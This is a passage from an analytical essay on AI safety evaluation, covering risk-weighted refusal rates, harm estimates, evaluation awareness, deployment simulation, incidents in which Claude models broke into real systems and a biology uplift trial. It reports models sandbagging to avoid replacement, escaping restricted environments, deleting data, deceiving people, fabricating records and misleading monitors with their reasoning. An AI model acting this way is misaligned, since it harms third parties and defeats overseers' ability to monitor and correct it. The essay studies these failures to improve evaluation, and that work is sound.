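| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 0.000011 | 11 |
| Hate | 95.1% | 0.14% | 0.000069 | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 0.0012 | 1,200 |
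| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 0.0115 | 11,500 |

The refusal rates for violence and sexual content differ by only about four percentage points, but unrefused sexual requests are nearly ten times as common as unrefused violent ones.

These figures come from the paper's appendix. In the latest version, a summary table in the main text still mistakenly swaps the refusal rates and products for violence and sexual content, but not the prevalences. The table's inputs would give about 0.0015 for violence and 0.0090 for sexual content, which don't match the printed products.

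The products also need careful interpretation because the formula treats every ambiguous response as a failure. AIR-Bench gives a refusal 1 point, an ambiguous response half a point and harmful compliance 0, but its refusal rate counts only responses that score the full point. The formula also counts supportive replies to people in crisis as failures, so the self-harm figure is closer to a count of conversations than of harms.

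Prevalence depends heavily on whose conversations researchers collect. Zhao and colleagues warn that their service may have attracted unusual users because it was anonymous and links to it spread on Reddit. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6.05% of user messages in WildChat, but only 0.16% in ShareGPT, another collection of ChatGPT conversations. At ShareGPT's prevalences of 0.08% for sexual content and 0.06% for violence, Haiku would fail to refuse about 155 sexual requests and 91 violent ones per million, and the tenfold gap between the two categories would shrink to less than twofold.

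The measured prevalence of toxicity also depends on the detector. A second tool, Detoxify, flagged 8.12% of WildChat's user messages, but both tools flagged only 3.73%. When Zhao and colleagues checked messages that only one tool had flagged, most were toxic, so an estimate from either tool alone is probably too low.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge these biases and claim only that even rough prevalence data can change how people should interpret a benchmark. They are right, but the size of the change depends on the data.

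### Adding severity

Weighting by prevalence alone can make the worse of two models look safer. In the same results, Claude 3 Opus refused more requests than Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, in self-harm, hate and violence, but fewer in sexual content (68.8% against 80.2%). The unweighted average of the four refusal rates is slightly higher for Opus, at 85% against 83%. But because sexual requests outnumber all the others, the calibrated frequencies add up to about 0.020 for Opus and 0.014 for Llama, which makes Llama look safer.

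Opus ranks ahead again only if a failure in the other three categories is, on average, more than about 15 times as bad as one involving sexual content. Someone who worries mainly about help with violence might think it is, while someone running a service for children might not. Yu and colleagues write that their weighting preserves the ranking of models. It does within a category, where it multiplies every model's failure rate by the same number, but it can change the ranking by total across categories.

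Grading severity also captures differences that are lost in a pass-or-fail score. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026) uses human labels to place prompts and responses on a four-level scale from safe to high severity. In its sample, 61% of responses were less harmful than the prompt, 36% were equally harmful and 3% were more harmful. In some of that 3%, the prompt was harmless and the response added harmful detail that nobody had requested. *HarmProfile* (2026) criticises safety evaluation for focusing on whether a model refuses, and instead analyses what models produce when they don't.

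Adding up severity grades requires deciding how much worse each level is than the one below. On a scale from 0 to 3, evenly spaced values make one failure at the top level equal to three at the lowest harmful level. Values of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1 make it equal to ten. Yu and colleagues found that benchmarks often leave the spacing between levels unclear. They recommend two scales with established definitions as better models: the Common Vulnerability Scoring System for software flaws and the Abbreviated Injury Scale from trauma medicine.

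Severity and likelihood can also depend on the user. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) has graders score each response on two seven-point scales, for how likely it is to harm the specific user and how severe the harm could be. Advising a person with no income to take on major debt gets the top score for likelihood, though the same advice might be fine for someone with a good salary. A harm scored 6 isn't necessarily twice as likely or twice as severe as one scored 3, so multiplying the two scores would not give expected harm.

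*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) rates the severity and likelihood of the ways a benchmark can mislead its users. It adapts its four severity levels from a US defence standard, but the likelihoods come from the assessors' judgement. Every failure starts with a likelihood of 1, the worst case, and assessors lower it if the benchmark's developers show that they have guarded against that failure.

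### A liability estimate, factor by factor

Yu and colleagues go furthest, converting a failure rate into an annual cost in an example about copyright. Their imagined chatbot service has 1,000 daily users who each send ten queries, or 3.65 million queries a year. They assume that about 1% of these, or 36,500, are attempts to jailbreak the model into reproducing copyrighted material. The model fails on 0.6% of the attempts, or 219. About 0.2% of those failures lead to legal liability, or 0.44 cases a year, at a cost of $31,591 each. The expected liability is about $14,000 a year. Yu and colleagues round the factors to powers of ten and get $10,000.

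The 0.6% failure rate is the only factor that comes from a safety benchmark. HarmBench measured it by testing GPT-4 Turbo on copyright requests with a fixed set of jailbreak templates that people had shared online, so it describes that model and those templates.

The 1% is much weaker. WildChat's users pasted in seven well-known jailbreak prompts 9,845 times, and Yu and colleagues divide this by the dataset's 1,039,785 conversations, which they call queries. If each use was a single message, they should have divided by the 2.6 million turns instead, which gives less than 0.4%. A bigger problem is that three prompts with erotic names account for about two-thirds of the uses, and none of the seven has a name that suggests copyright. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no reliable figure for the share of jailbreaks that concern copyright, so they use the share of queries that involve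 any jailbreak. If one jailbreak in a hundred concerned copyright, the estimate would fall to about $140. On the other hand, they leave out people who ask for the text of a paywalled article without using a jailbreak.

For the chance of liability, they divide 3,944 copyright lawsuits filed in a year by roughly two million takedown notices. This is a guess by analogy. A takedown notice usually concerns material the copyright owner has found online, whereas a chatbot's reply is private and the owner may never see it. Not every lawsuit ends in a payment, either. But one lawsuit could cover millions of replies, which the calculation doesn't allow for.

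The number of users is an assumption. Yu and colleagues call the service medium-sized, but 1,000 daily users is far fewer than any well-known chatbot has. With a million daily users and nothing else changed, the estimate would be about $14 million. The $31,591 comes from data on 202 awards in US copyright cases between 2011 and 2020. It is a typical award, and probably well below the average.

So two of the five factors rest on measurements of roughly the right thing, two are loose proxies and one is a choice. Even a perfect estimate would measure only the company's expected legal costs, not authors' losses, and the company could reduce those costs by hiring better lawyers.

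### Teenagers who ask chatbots for help

Yu and colleagues' other example is closer to physical harm. They tested the models behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude on conversations in which American teenagers reveal mental health problems, sometimes directly and sometimes through hints, role-play or a series of messages. A language model graded the replies on a scale developed for therapists who treat young people. Its grades exactly matched an expert's on 77% of 30 sampled replies, a small sample when the worst mistakes are often subtle.

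To estimate exposure, they multiply four numbers: how many teenagers use AI for mental health advice, how often they do so each month, the share of teenagers who use each chatbot, and how common the problem is. They then multiply exposure by the average severity of the scenarios and by how far the replies fall short, which gives a "burden" of potential harm. For suicide attempts that result in injury, the paper prints these figures:

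| Model | Platform share | Replies below standard | Monthly interactions | Burden | Relative burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 12.5% | 46,200 | 15,900 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 10% | 9.7% | 14,000 | 7,700 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3% | 12.5% | 2,300 | 1,200 | 1 |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 fall below the standard equally often, but GPT-5.6 Sol has about 14 times the burden because ChatGPT has about 20 times as many teenage users. Per interaction, GPT-5.6 Sol's burden is roughly 30% lower than Claude's (14 divided by 20 is 0.7), presumably because its poor replies fall short by less or occur in less severe scenarios. A parent choosing a chatbot should look at the burden per interaction, whereas an official deciding which company to contact first should look at the total.

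The Gemini row doesn't fit the stated formula, in which exposure rises in proportion to platform share. If ChatGPT's 59% share gives 46,200 interactions, Gemini's 10% should give about 7,800, not 14,000. The shares come from *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025*, a Pew Research Center survey (Faverio and Sidoti, 2025), which puts Gemini at 23%. Changing the share to 23% would give about 18,000, which still doesn't match. But all three rows fit if Gemini's share is 23% and "monthly interactions" means only those with a substandard reply. The 10% is therefore probably a misprint, and the column seems to be mislabeled. The correction changes how the models compare, because Gemini's burden per interaction would be about twice Claude's with a 10% share but is slightly lower than Claude's with 23%.

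Other inputs are also uncertain. The survey asked teenagers whether they ever use each chatbot, not which ones they use for mental health advice. About 44 of its 1,458 respondents used Claude, so sampling error alone could put Claude's share between about 2% and 4%, and the 14-fold difference between about 10-fold and 20-fold. Yu and colleagues also assume that 5.4 million American teenagers use AI for mental health advice, but the study they cite included young adults as well. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) found that 12% of teenagers had received emotional support from chatbots, or about 2.5 million if there are 21 million Americans aged 13 to 17. Using the lower figure would roughly halve every model's estimated burden but leave the comparison between models unchanged.

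One of the paper's results also looks doubtful. The paper estimates that 4.2% of teenagers' ChatGPT conversations about self-injury without suicidal intent, or about 100,000 a month, get replies with too little empathy or understanding. That implies 2.4 million such conversations a month, from an estimated 3.2 million teenagers who ask ChatGPT for mental health advice. This total seems high, probably because the team used a survey of how common each problem is among students as a proxy for how often they discuss it with a chatbot, and students who have a problem may not bring it up. Yu and colleagues intend the burden for comparing models and setting priorities, and say it doesn't estimate how many people come to harm.

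### The objection from false precision

Some safety researchers think calculations like these do more harm than good, because a figure such as $14,000 looks like a finding even when it rests on guesses. Errors also multiply, so if each of five inputs could be three times too high or too low, their product could be off by a factor of 243 in the worst case, and by about 12 if the errors are independent and partly cancel out. Yu and colleagues cite a more fundamental objection from Roel Dobbe, who studies the safety of whole systems and argues that this approach may be inappropriate for AI because failures emerge from complex interactions between people and technology, not from components that break at random.

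Yu and colleagues reply that the same is true of nuclear power and aviation, where engineers still estimate probabilities but treat them as approximate and incomplete. The engineers use the estimates to find the largest sources of risk and compare orders of magnitude, then add safety margins.

Interpreting a bare score also requires assumptions, but they can go unstated. Anyone who treats an overall refusal rate as a measure of risk assumes that dangerous requests arrive in the same proportions as the prompts in the benchmark and that every failure is equally bad. Both assumptions are almost certainly false. In the copyright example, the 1% is explicit, so a critic can replace it.

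Numerical forecasts are also easier to prove wrong. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) points out that a forecast of "significantly" more damage is hard to test, whereas a forecast of ten times more damage can be compared with yearly records of harm. If the records show no rise, the modelers have to revise their model. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) accepts that quantitative estimates are only as valid as their assumptions, but argues that they help people find the steps where AI adds most to a risk and which they should therefore protect first.

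This reply works well against people who already judge risk from scores alone. It works less well against someone who only wants to know which of two models refuses more of the same requests, since that comparison needs no estimate of prevalence. The reply also doesn't justify giving a single figure without a range.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) shows how to include the range. It divides nine kinds of cyberattack into steps and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. Human experts and language models simulating experts estimate a range for each factor from a model's scores on two cybersecurity benchmarks. A computer then repeatedly draws a value for each factor from its range and multiplies the values, producing a spread of possible losses instead of one figure.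 The spread reflects only the uncertainty the experts recognise, so it will be too narrow if they share a mistaken belief about how attackers work.

Yu and colleagues suggest treating benchmark failure rates as lower bounds on the risk in use and multiplying them by a safety factor. This is sensible for a test of ordinary requests that leaves out known dangers, but less so as a general rule, because a benchmark made entirely of jailbreaks may produce a far higher failure rate than ordinary use would.

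### Why averages handle rare catastrophes badly

All these calculations produce an average, which can be the same for many small losses as for one enormous loss. Suppose one AI product costs each of 1,000 people $1,000 every year. Another has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a $10 billion disaster and otherwise does no damage. Both have an expected loss of $1 million a year. An insurer could easily cover the first, but the second could bankrupt it. If the disaster killed people or couldn't be reversed, later years without a disaster wouldn't make up for it.

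The average is also hardest to estimate when most of the harm comes from rare disasters. If the chance of disaster were really 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 10,000, the second product's expected loss would be $10 million, but in either case it would probably go ten years without a disaster. Benchmarks have the same problem on a smaller scale, since even a long run of tests without a failure doesn't rule out rare failures.

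The copyright example has a mild version of this problem. Awards in Yu and colleagues' data range from hundreds of dollars to millions, and their $31,591 figure is an average taken on a logarithmic scale, which gives a typical award. Calculating an expected loss requires the ordinary average. If the awards follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, with the spread the paper reports, the ordinary average is about $400,000 and the expected liability rises from $14,000 to nearly $180,000 a year. About 60% of that average would come from the largest 2% of awards, which is four or five cases out of 202. Adding or removing one huge award could therefore change the estimate more than a large improvement in the model's failure rate.

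For catastrophes, even the prevalence term can mislead. If a million logged conversations contain no serious attempt to make a biological weapon, the formula gives a risk of zero. But one capable attacker among hundreds of millions of users might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Past prevalence is also a poor guide to future attempts, because an attacker might choose a new model once it is good enough to help.

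Keeping likelihood and severity separate avoids some of these problems. The UK's National Risk Register plots risks on a grid with one axis for each, so a rare catastrophe and a common nuisance appear in different places. Yu and colleagues also cite a scheme for AI with likelihoods as low as one in a trillion and harms ranging up to more than 500 million deaths. Multiplying one in a trillion by 500 million gives an expected 0.0005 deaths, which looks negligible, whereas a grid would still show the 500 million. Both approaches require an estimate of likelihood, which can't be taken directly from benchmarks or chat logs when the event has never happened.

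## Whether test results predict behaviour in deployment

Any estimate of harm based on a test's failure rate, like the earlier comparison of two Claude models, assumes that the model fails about as often in real use. This assumption depends on the test's predictive validity, which takes two forms.

A safety test can predict how models will rank in deployment without predicting how often they will fail. Suppose model A fails 10% of a test's cases and model B fails 5%, while in deployment A fails in 0.4% of comparable situations and B in 0.1%. The test ranks the models correctly but overstates A's failure rate 25-fold and B's 50-fold. The developer can fairly use the test results to claim that B is safer than A, but not that B is safe enough, because that depends on whether B's failure rate in deployment is below some limit.

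A test can also estimate failure rates roughly correctly and still rank models in the wrong order. A forecast that is always within a factor of two of the true rate can show that a failure rate of about 1 in 100,000 is below a limit of 1 in 1,000, but it is too imprecise to rank two models whose true rates differ by a fifth.

### Models that did worse in the test

Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), a press account of an OpenAI study, reports that the researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how often six models respected warnings in a test and in comparable real situations. They took the real situations from anonymised logs of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six models respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

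OpenAI found that models that do a lot of metagaming behaved worse in tests than in real use. Metagaming means reasoning about how someone will grade or oversee a task, as well as about the task itself. OpenAI calls the result somewhat surprising, and it is the opposite of what one would expect if models behaved best when they knew they were being watched. In their written reasoning, the models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

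The models' success seems to have depended more on what they thought the test was for than on whether they noticed they were being tested. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they inferred that they should resist prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads. A model looking for planted instructions may dismiss a genuine warning as one of them.

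These figures don't prove that wrong guesses caused the failures, since a confusing case could make a model both misread the test and miss the warning. Wrong guesses also can't easily explain the largest gaps. Overall success in the test was 46.1%, and it would have been only about 15 points higher if every attempt had gone as well as those with the right guess. Hsu and Arnesen acknowledge that they could match test cases to real ones only approximately, so harder test cases may explain some of the gap.

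The test was better at ordering the models. OpenAI reports that models with higher test scores tended to do better in production too, so the test can help a developer notice that a new model has got worse. But with only six models, a rank correlation of 0.6 or more would turn up about 12% of the time even if test scores and real behaviour were unrelated. The gaps between test and production scores also vary enough for two models to swap places. A model that scores 60% in the test and 10 points higher in production ends up at 70%, behind one that scores 40% in the test and 37 points higher in production, at 77%.

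By itself, the test is nearly useless for estimating the actual rate. With gaps of this size, a model that scores 50% could have a rate anywhere from about 60% to 87% in real use, so a developer couldn't tell from the score whether the model met a standard of, say, 80%. The test's failure rates were also higher than the real ones, so they can't serve as the lower bounds that Yu and colleagues proposed.

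### How researchers measure evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) traces the term to 2025 work by Needham and colleagues, who found that leading models could distinguish test transcripts from ones that resembled ordinary use. The worry is that a model might behave well only when it recognises a test. One outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

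Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured evaluation awareness in OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in three ways. They showed a separate copy of the model a complete transcript and asked whether it came from a test or from real use. A monitor, which was another language model, searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for explicit statements that someone was testing its alignment, and a further monitor searched for metagaming.

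| Source of the transcripts | Copy identifies a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed real conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench, a programming test | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

Scheming here means covertly pursuing goals that the developer didn't intend, and reward hacking means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. The copies identified almost every test, largely from obvious signs such as exam-style questions. The real conversations they mistook for tests mostly involved people informally testing the chatbot or asking for help with schoolwork.

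Questioning a copy of the model shows what it can recognise when asked, which may not be what the model was considering during the test. Monitors can detect only what the model wrote down. In nearly three-quarters of the scheming tests, GPT-5.2 wrote nothing about an alignment test, although a copy could identify practically all of them as tests. A low rate of explicit statements is therefore weak evidence that a model mistook the tests for real use.

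None of these rates shows whether awareness of being tested changed what the model did, so a developer that publishes only such rates leaves out what a reader most needs to know. Williams and colleagues also asked monitors to judge whether awareness influenced GPT-5.2's decisions, and the monitors found this influence more often in the alignment tests than in replayed conversations. But the monitors are themselves models, interpreting GPT-5.2's explanations. Intervening on a model's internal activity gives stronger evidence. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers suppressed the activity associated with recognising a test, and the model misbehaved more. This suggests that the model had behaved well partly because it recognised the test.

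However, recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave well. *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that when Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, assessed Meta's Muse Spark, it found the highest rate of explicit evaluation awareness it had seen. The model mentioned Apollo by name and called the scenarios "classic alignment honeypots", yet still took covert actions and deliberately underperformed so that Meta would keep it in use. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), an outside attempt to reproduce an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, found that its agents often concluded that the task was a test. It argues that this probably isn't the main explanation for the agents' actions, and notes that OpenAI's own agents had recognised a test during the real attack.

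Evaluation awareness appears to be increasing. OpenAI found that metagaming rose, in games as well as in tests, during some of the training meant to make o3 and later models more capable. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's report that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra but did about as well on most alignment tests. He takes the similar scores as a sign that developers are losing ground, because he expects the tests to become more misleading. He may be right, but the study of warnings gives reason for caution because it found that awareness went with scores that were too low.

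### Making a test look like real work

If models recognise tests by their artificial details, testers can try to remove those details. The UK AI Security Institute's *Investigating models for misalignment* describes a test environment that simulates a coding agent's work inside an AI company. The institute built it on Petri, Anthropic's open-source tool for testing alignment, and found that models considered the possibility of a test much less often in the new environment than in Petri itself.

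The researchers then looked separately at whether the surroundings or the task could reveal that a model was being tested. They took summaries of real coding jobs from the institute's own use of Claude Code, ran them in the new environment, and asked models to tell the results from the original work. The models couldn't do so reliably, which suggests that the surroundings were convincing. But a request to weaken a safety mechanism at an AI company looks suspicious however realistic the file system is, and the models could still reliably tell the alignment tests from ordinary work.

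UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reports no spontaneous sabotage by Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 in a later version of the tests, which contained 297 scenarios. If the scenarios were independent and typical of real research, zero cases in 297 would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%. The institute doesn't claim that the scenarios are typical, and all four models could tell them from real use when asked.

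The institute also gave the models work in which sabotage had already begun, to see whether they would continue it. Mythos Preview did so in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. This setting is less natural, because a model may rarely inherit another's sabotage, but it reveals differences between models that all score zero on the more natural test. Researchers do not yet know whether a model that continues sabotage is also more likely to start it, so they cannot convert the 7% into a rate for real use.

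### Replaying real conversations

A more thorough solution is to test models on real conversations. In deployment simulation, Williams and colleagues took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, and cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message. The new model then wrote the next reply. An automated audit searched the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and a grading model counted how often each known kind occurred. The team used these rates as its forecast and, after the new model's release, checked them by running the same graders on real conversations with it.

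Invented prompts are usually harder or more dangerous than what people ordinarily send. A random sample of real conversations contains each kind of request about as often as users make it, so the failure rate already reflects how common each kind is. As the table above shows, GPT-5.2 also seemed to suspect a test about as rarely in the replayed conversations as in the real ones.

The team tried the method on releases in the GPT-5 series between August 2025 and March 2026, using about 1.3 million conversations. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing forbidden sexual content or deceiving the user about tool use. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the real rates, so they could not adjust the forecasts to fit. However, the forecasts included one change that the team made to the method after the model's release.

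Deployment simulation was good at predicting whether misbehaviour would rise or fall from one model to the next. Williams and colleagues compared it with Challenging Prompts, an OpenAI test made from real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. In 13 cases, the real rate of misbehaviour had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. Simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, while Challenging Prompts did so in 7, about as many as would be expected by chance.

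Forecasting the rates themselves was harder. Over 60 comparisons, the forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. However, some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others, and a forecast that captures only that pattern can still correlate highly with the real rates. Assuming that every rate will stay the same as the previous model's requires no testing and is a more demanding baseline. For GPT-5.4, simulation came closer to the real rate than this baseline in 11 of the 20 categories and was no better on average.

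The forecast beat the assumption of no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates moved by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. This is an advantage because a developer most needs a forecast when a new model behaves differently. However, the developer doesn't know beforehand which categories will change.

The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something. The team forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method. To find the cause, they had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations, which removes any difference in what users asked. The largest errors came mainly from differences between the simulated and real environments,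 such as tools that behaved differently. The team estimates that the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold if the simulation had matched the real environment perfectly.

The real rate also changes over time. For a typical category, a single model's rate varied more over the weeks than it changed from one model to the next, though OpenAI's updates to ChatGPT's instructions may explain some of this. A forecast that is accurate for the month of release can therefore be wrong a few months later.

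Agents that use tools are the hardest to simulate. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, and each result can depend on files or services that have since changed. Testing an unreleased model on live systems would risk causing the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another model invent the tools' responses, then showed a judge model one real and one simulated session and asked it to pick the real one. At first the judge chose the simulated session 11.6% of the time. After the team gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only access to network services, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. OpenAI still warns that inconsistent tool responses can reveal a simulation, and expects later models to be better at noticing them.

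Outsiders can use the method only in a weaker form, because the best conversations to replay are in the developer's private logs. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, their forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The WildChat forecasts still identified which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, which is better than chance but a poor basis for choosing between two similar products.

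Even with private data, tests can miss rare failures. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million has only about a 10% chance of including one. Before GPT-5.4's release, the team predicted that no new kind of misbehaviour would appear at or above roughly 3 cases per 100,000, and found none, but rarer kinds could still occur. Replaying old conversations can also miss new dangers when a more capable model attracts new uses. OpenAI says it has already used the method to inform safeguards and release decisions, and Williams and colleagues recommend using it in addition to stress tests.

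OpenAI uses auditor agents to look for failures that are too rare or too serious to wait for. These agents are AI systems that repeatedly alter a task to draw out misbehaviour. They have caught models using other people's credentials to finish a job and fabricating replacement records without telling the user. This kind of search can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it will happen, because the auditor keeps changing the conditions until something goes wrong.

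### Four incidents that auditing didn't predict

Anthropic has described four incidents in which Claude models got into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, all built by the same outside partner. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open. They also ran without the safeguards against cyberattacks in the released products.

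Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, and then got into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 confused a real company with the fictional one in its exercise, downloaded user data and deleted records. An internal research model broke into a third party's system but stopped when it recognised a real company's name. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon an exercise that had become impossible but couldn't, and then broke into an outside system.

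Anthropic's auditing before release had not led it to expect misalignment this severe. The company had seen milder recklessness and biased reasoning in earlier models, but it had never run a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the rules. Opus 4.7 has a perfect record in UK AISI's sabotage scenarios, but those results are little help in predicting whether a model will check that it has permission to attack a website.

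One set of tests did give a faint warning. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which practised on tasks designed to teach the model to respect boundaries, such as impossible tasks where it was rewarded for giving up. The version without this practice did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was no larger than Anthropic had seen between other training runs, and employees found that version much more usable. Anthropic released it, and now considers leaving out the practice a mistake that probably made the model less aligned. The tests ranked the two versions correctly but didn't show how much the difference would matter.

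The incidents happened in exercises, so they don't give a failure rate for ordinary use. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely when nobody has asked Claude to carry out a cyberattack and the normal safeguards are running. It searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. Dividing the four incidents by 481 million would give a misleading failure rate, because many of those transcripts probably gave the model no chance to reach a real system. Anthropic has agreed to give METR access for an independent investigation.

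Luck also affected how the incidents ended. When Anthropic replayed the moment when the internal research model had stopped its attack, the model stopped again within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. A single real event, like a small test, can make a model look better than it is.

The Mythos 5 incident also shows the danger of measuring evaluation awareness by what a model writes. The model's reasoning repeatedly described the internet as a simulation, and in July Anthropic largely took this at face value. Anthropic later showed the evidence from the incident to separate copies of the model, one piece at a time. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be likely signs of a real system, whereas Mythos 5 had clearly reached that judgement in only about 1% of its actions during the incident. Anthropic now thinks the model was reasoning towards the conclusion that let it continue.

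This reasoning also misled one of the systems that Anthropic uses to review its models' activity. The system flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could see the reasoning, and about half when it couldn't. Similar automated graders are used to measure rates of misbehaviour in real use, so a low rate there can also be partly a measurement error.

### Recreating the incidents

Anthropic then built exercises that resembled the incidents, with an AI auditor simulating the rest of the world. In one exercise, the model could solve the task only by breaking the rules. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system, in 82% of 150 runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. Another exercise measured how often models tried to escape a restricted environment while doing ordinary technical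 work.

| Model | Severely harmful action | Attempt to leave the restricted environment |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The two newer models are clearly better than Mythos 5 on both measures, but Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 took severely harmful actions less often than either of them. Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave the restricted environment more often than Mythos 5 did, although Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 did worse than all its other production models across the simulations.

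The rank correlation between the two columns is exactly zero. Eight models are too few to establish that the two behaviours are unrelated, and Anthropic has reservations about how precisely these tests rank its models. But if rankings on one test of recklessness don't predict rankings on another with the same models and the same kind of auditor, it is hard to be confident that either test predicts how the models would rank in real use.

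The percentages are even less reliable as forecasts. The auditor adapts to each model and tries to provoke misbehaviour, so Anthropic expects the figures to be higher than a fixed test would give. Nobody knows how often an agent in real use faces an impossible task with unclear limits, so Mythos 5's 82% can't be turned into a forecast.

Anthropic also replayed the real transcripts up to just before a harmful step and had several models take the next turn. At the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its attack, Opus 5 held back every time, Mythos 5.1 about 85% of the time, and Mythos 5 about 23% of the time. In the research model's transcript, however, Opus 5 almost never held back, while Mythos 5 held back about 38% of the time. The replays start from real events, but each model gets only one turn and continues from decisions already made in the transcript, so the results may not show what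 it would have done from the beginning.

The hardest problem for the simulated exercises is that they can't directly measure how often a model mistakes reality for a simulation, because a model can't make that mistake inside a simulation. In every run of the main exercise that led to severe harm, the model had said, correctly, that at least part of its situation was fake. Mythos 5 had said the same during the real incident, when it was wrong. If a model behaves recklessly only when it thinks nothing is real, the risk depends on how often it makes this mistake.

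## Alternative measures based on trials, incidents and accident rates

Even a perfectly realistic test measures only the model's output. Some researchers, regulators and insurers want measures closer to actual harm: what people manage to do with a model's help, which harms become known, and how often accidents happen for a given amount of use.

### What people achieve with a model's help

An uplift trial compares what people achieve with and without a model. Biosecurity researchers want such trials because written tests leave out the laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran what they describe as the largest public trial of this kind. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience attempted tasks modelled on the steps for making a virus from its known genetic sequence.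 They worked with a type of virus used in gene therapy, not a dangerous pathogen.

The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters, and 76 to use only the internet. Staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

Only 4 of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 who used the internet without models (6.6%). The models did seem to help with parts of the work. In cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing), 68.8% of the model group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, although chance could explain the gap. The model group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

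The same generation of models had looked much stronger on written tests. Hong and colleagues chose them for their benchmark scores, and report that leading models outperformed experts on tests of biological knowledge, protocol development and troubleshooting. One explanation for the difference is that experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or notice a wrong answer, and the models often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and reagents. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

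The comparison of 5.2% with 6.6% is weak evidence in either direction because so few people finished. Two more completions in the model group would have given it the higher rate. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of using a model ranges from cutting the chance of success by about three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

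In a statistical analysis that pooled all five tasks, help from AI made success on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes no effect, and the analysis deserves less weight because it was chosen after the results were known. The result still gives a rough upper limit, since a tenfold benefit for novices using mid-2025 models would be hard to reconcile with these data.

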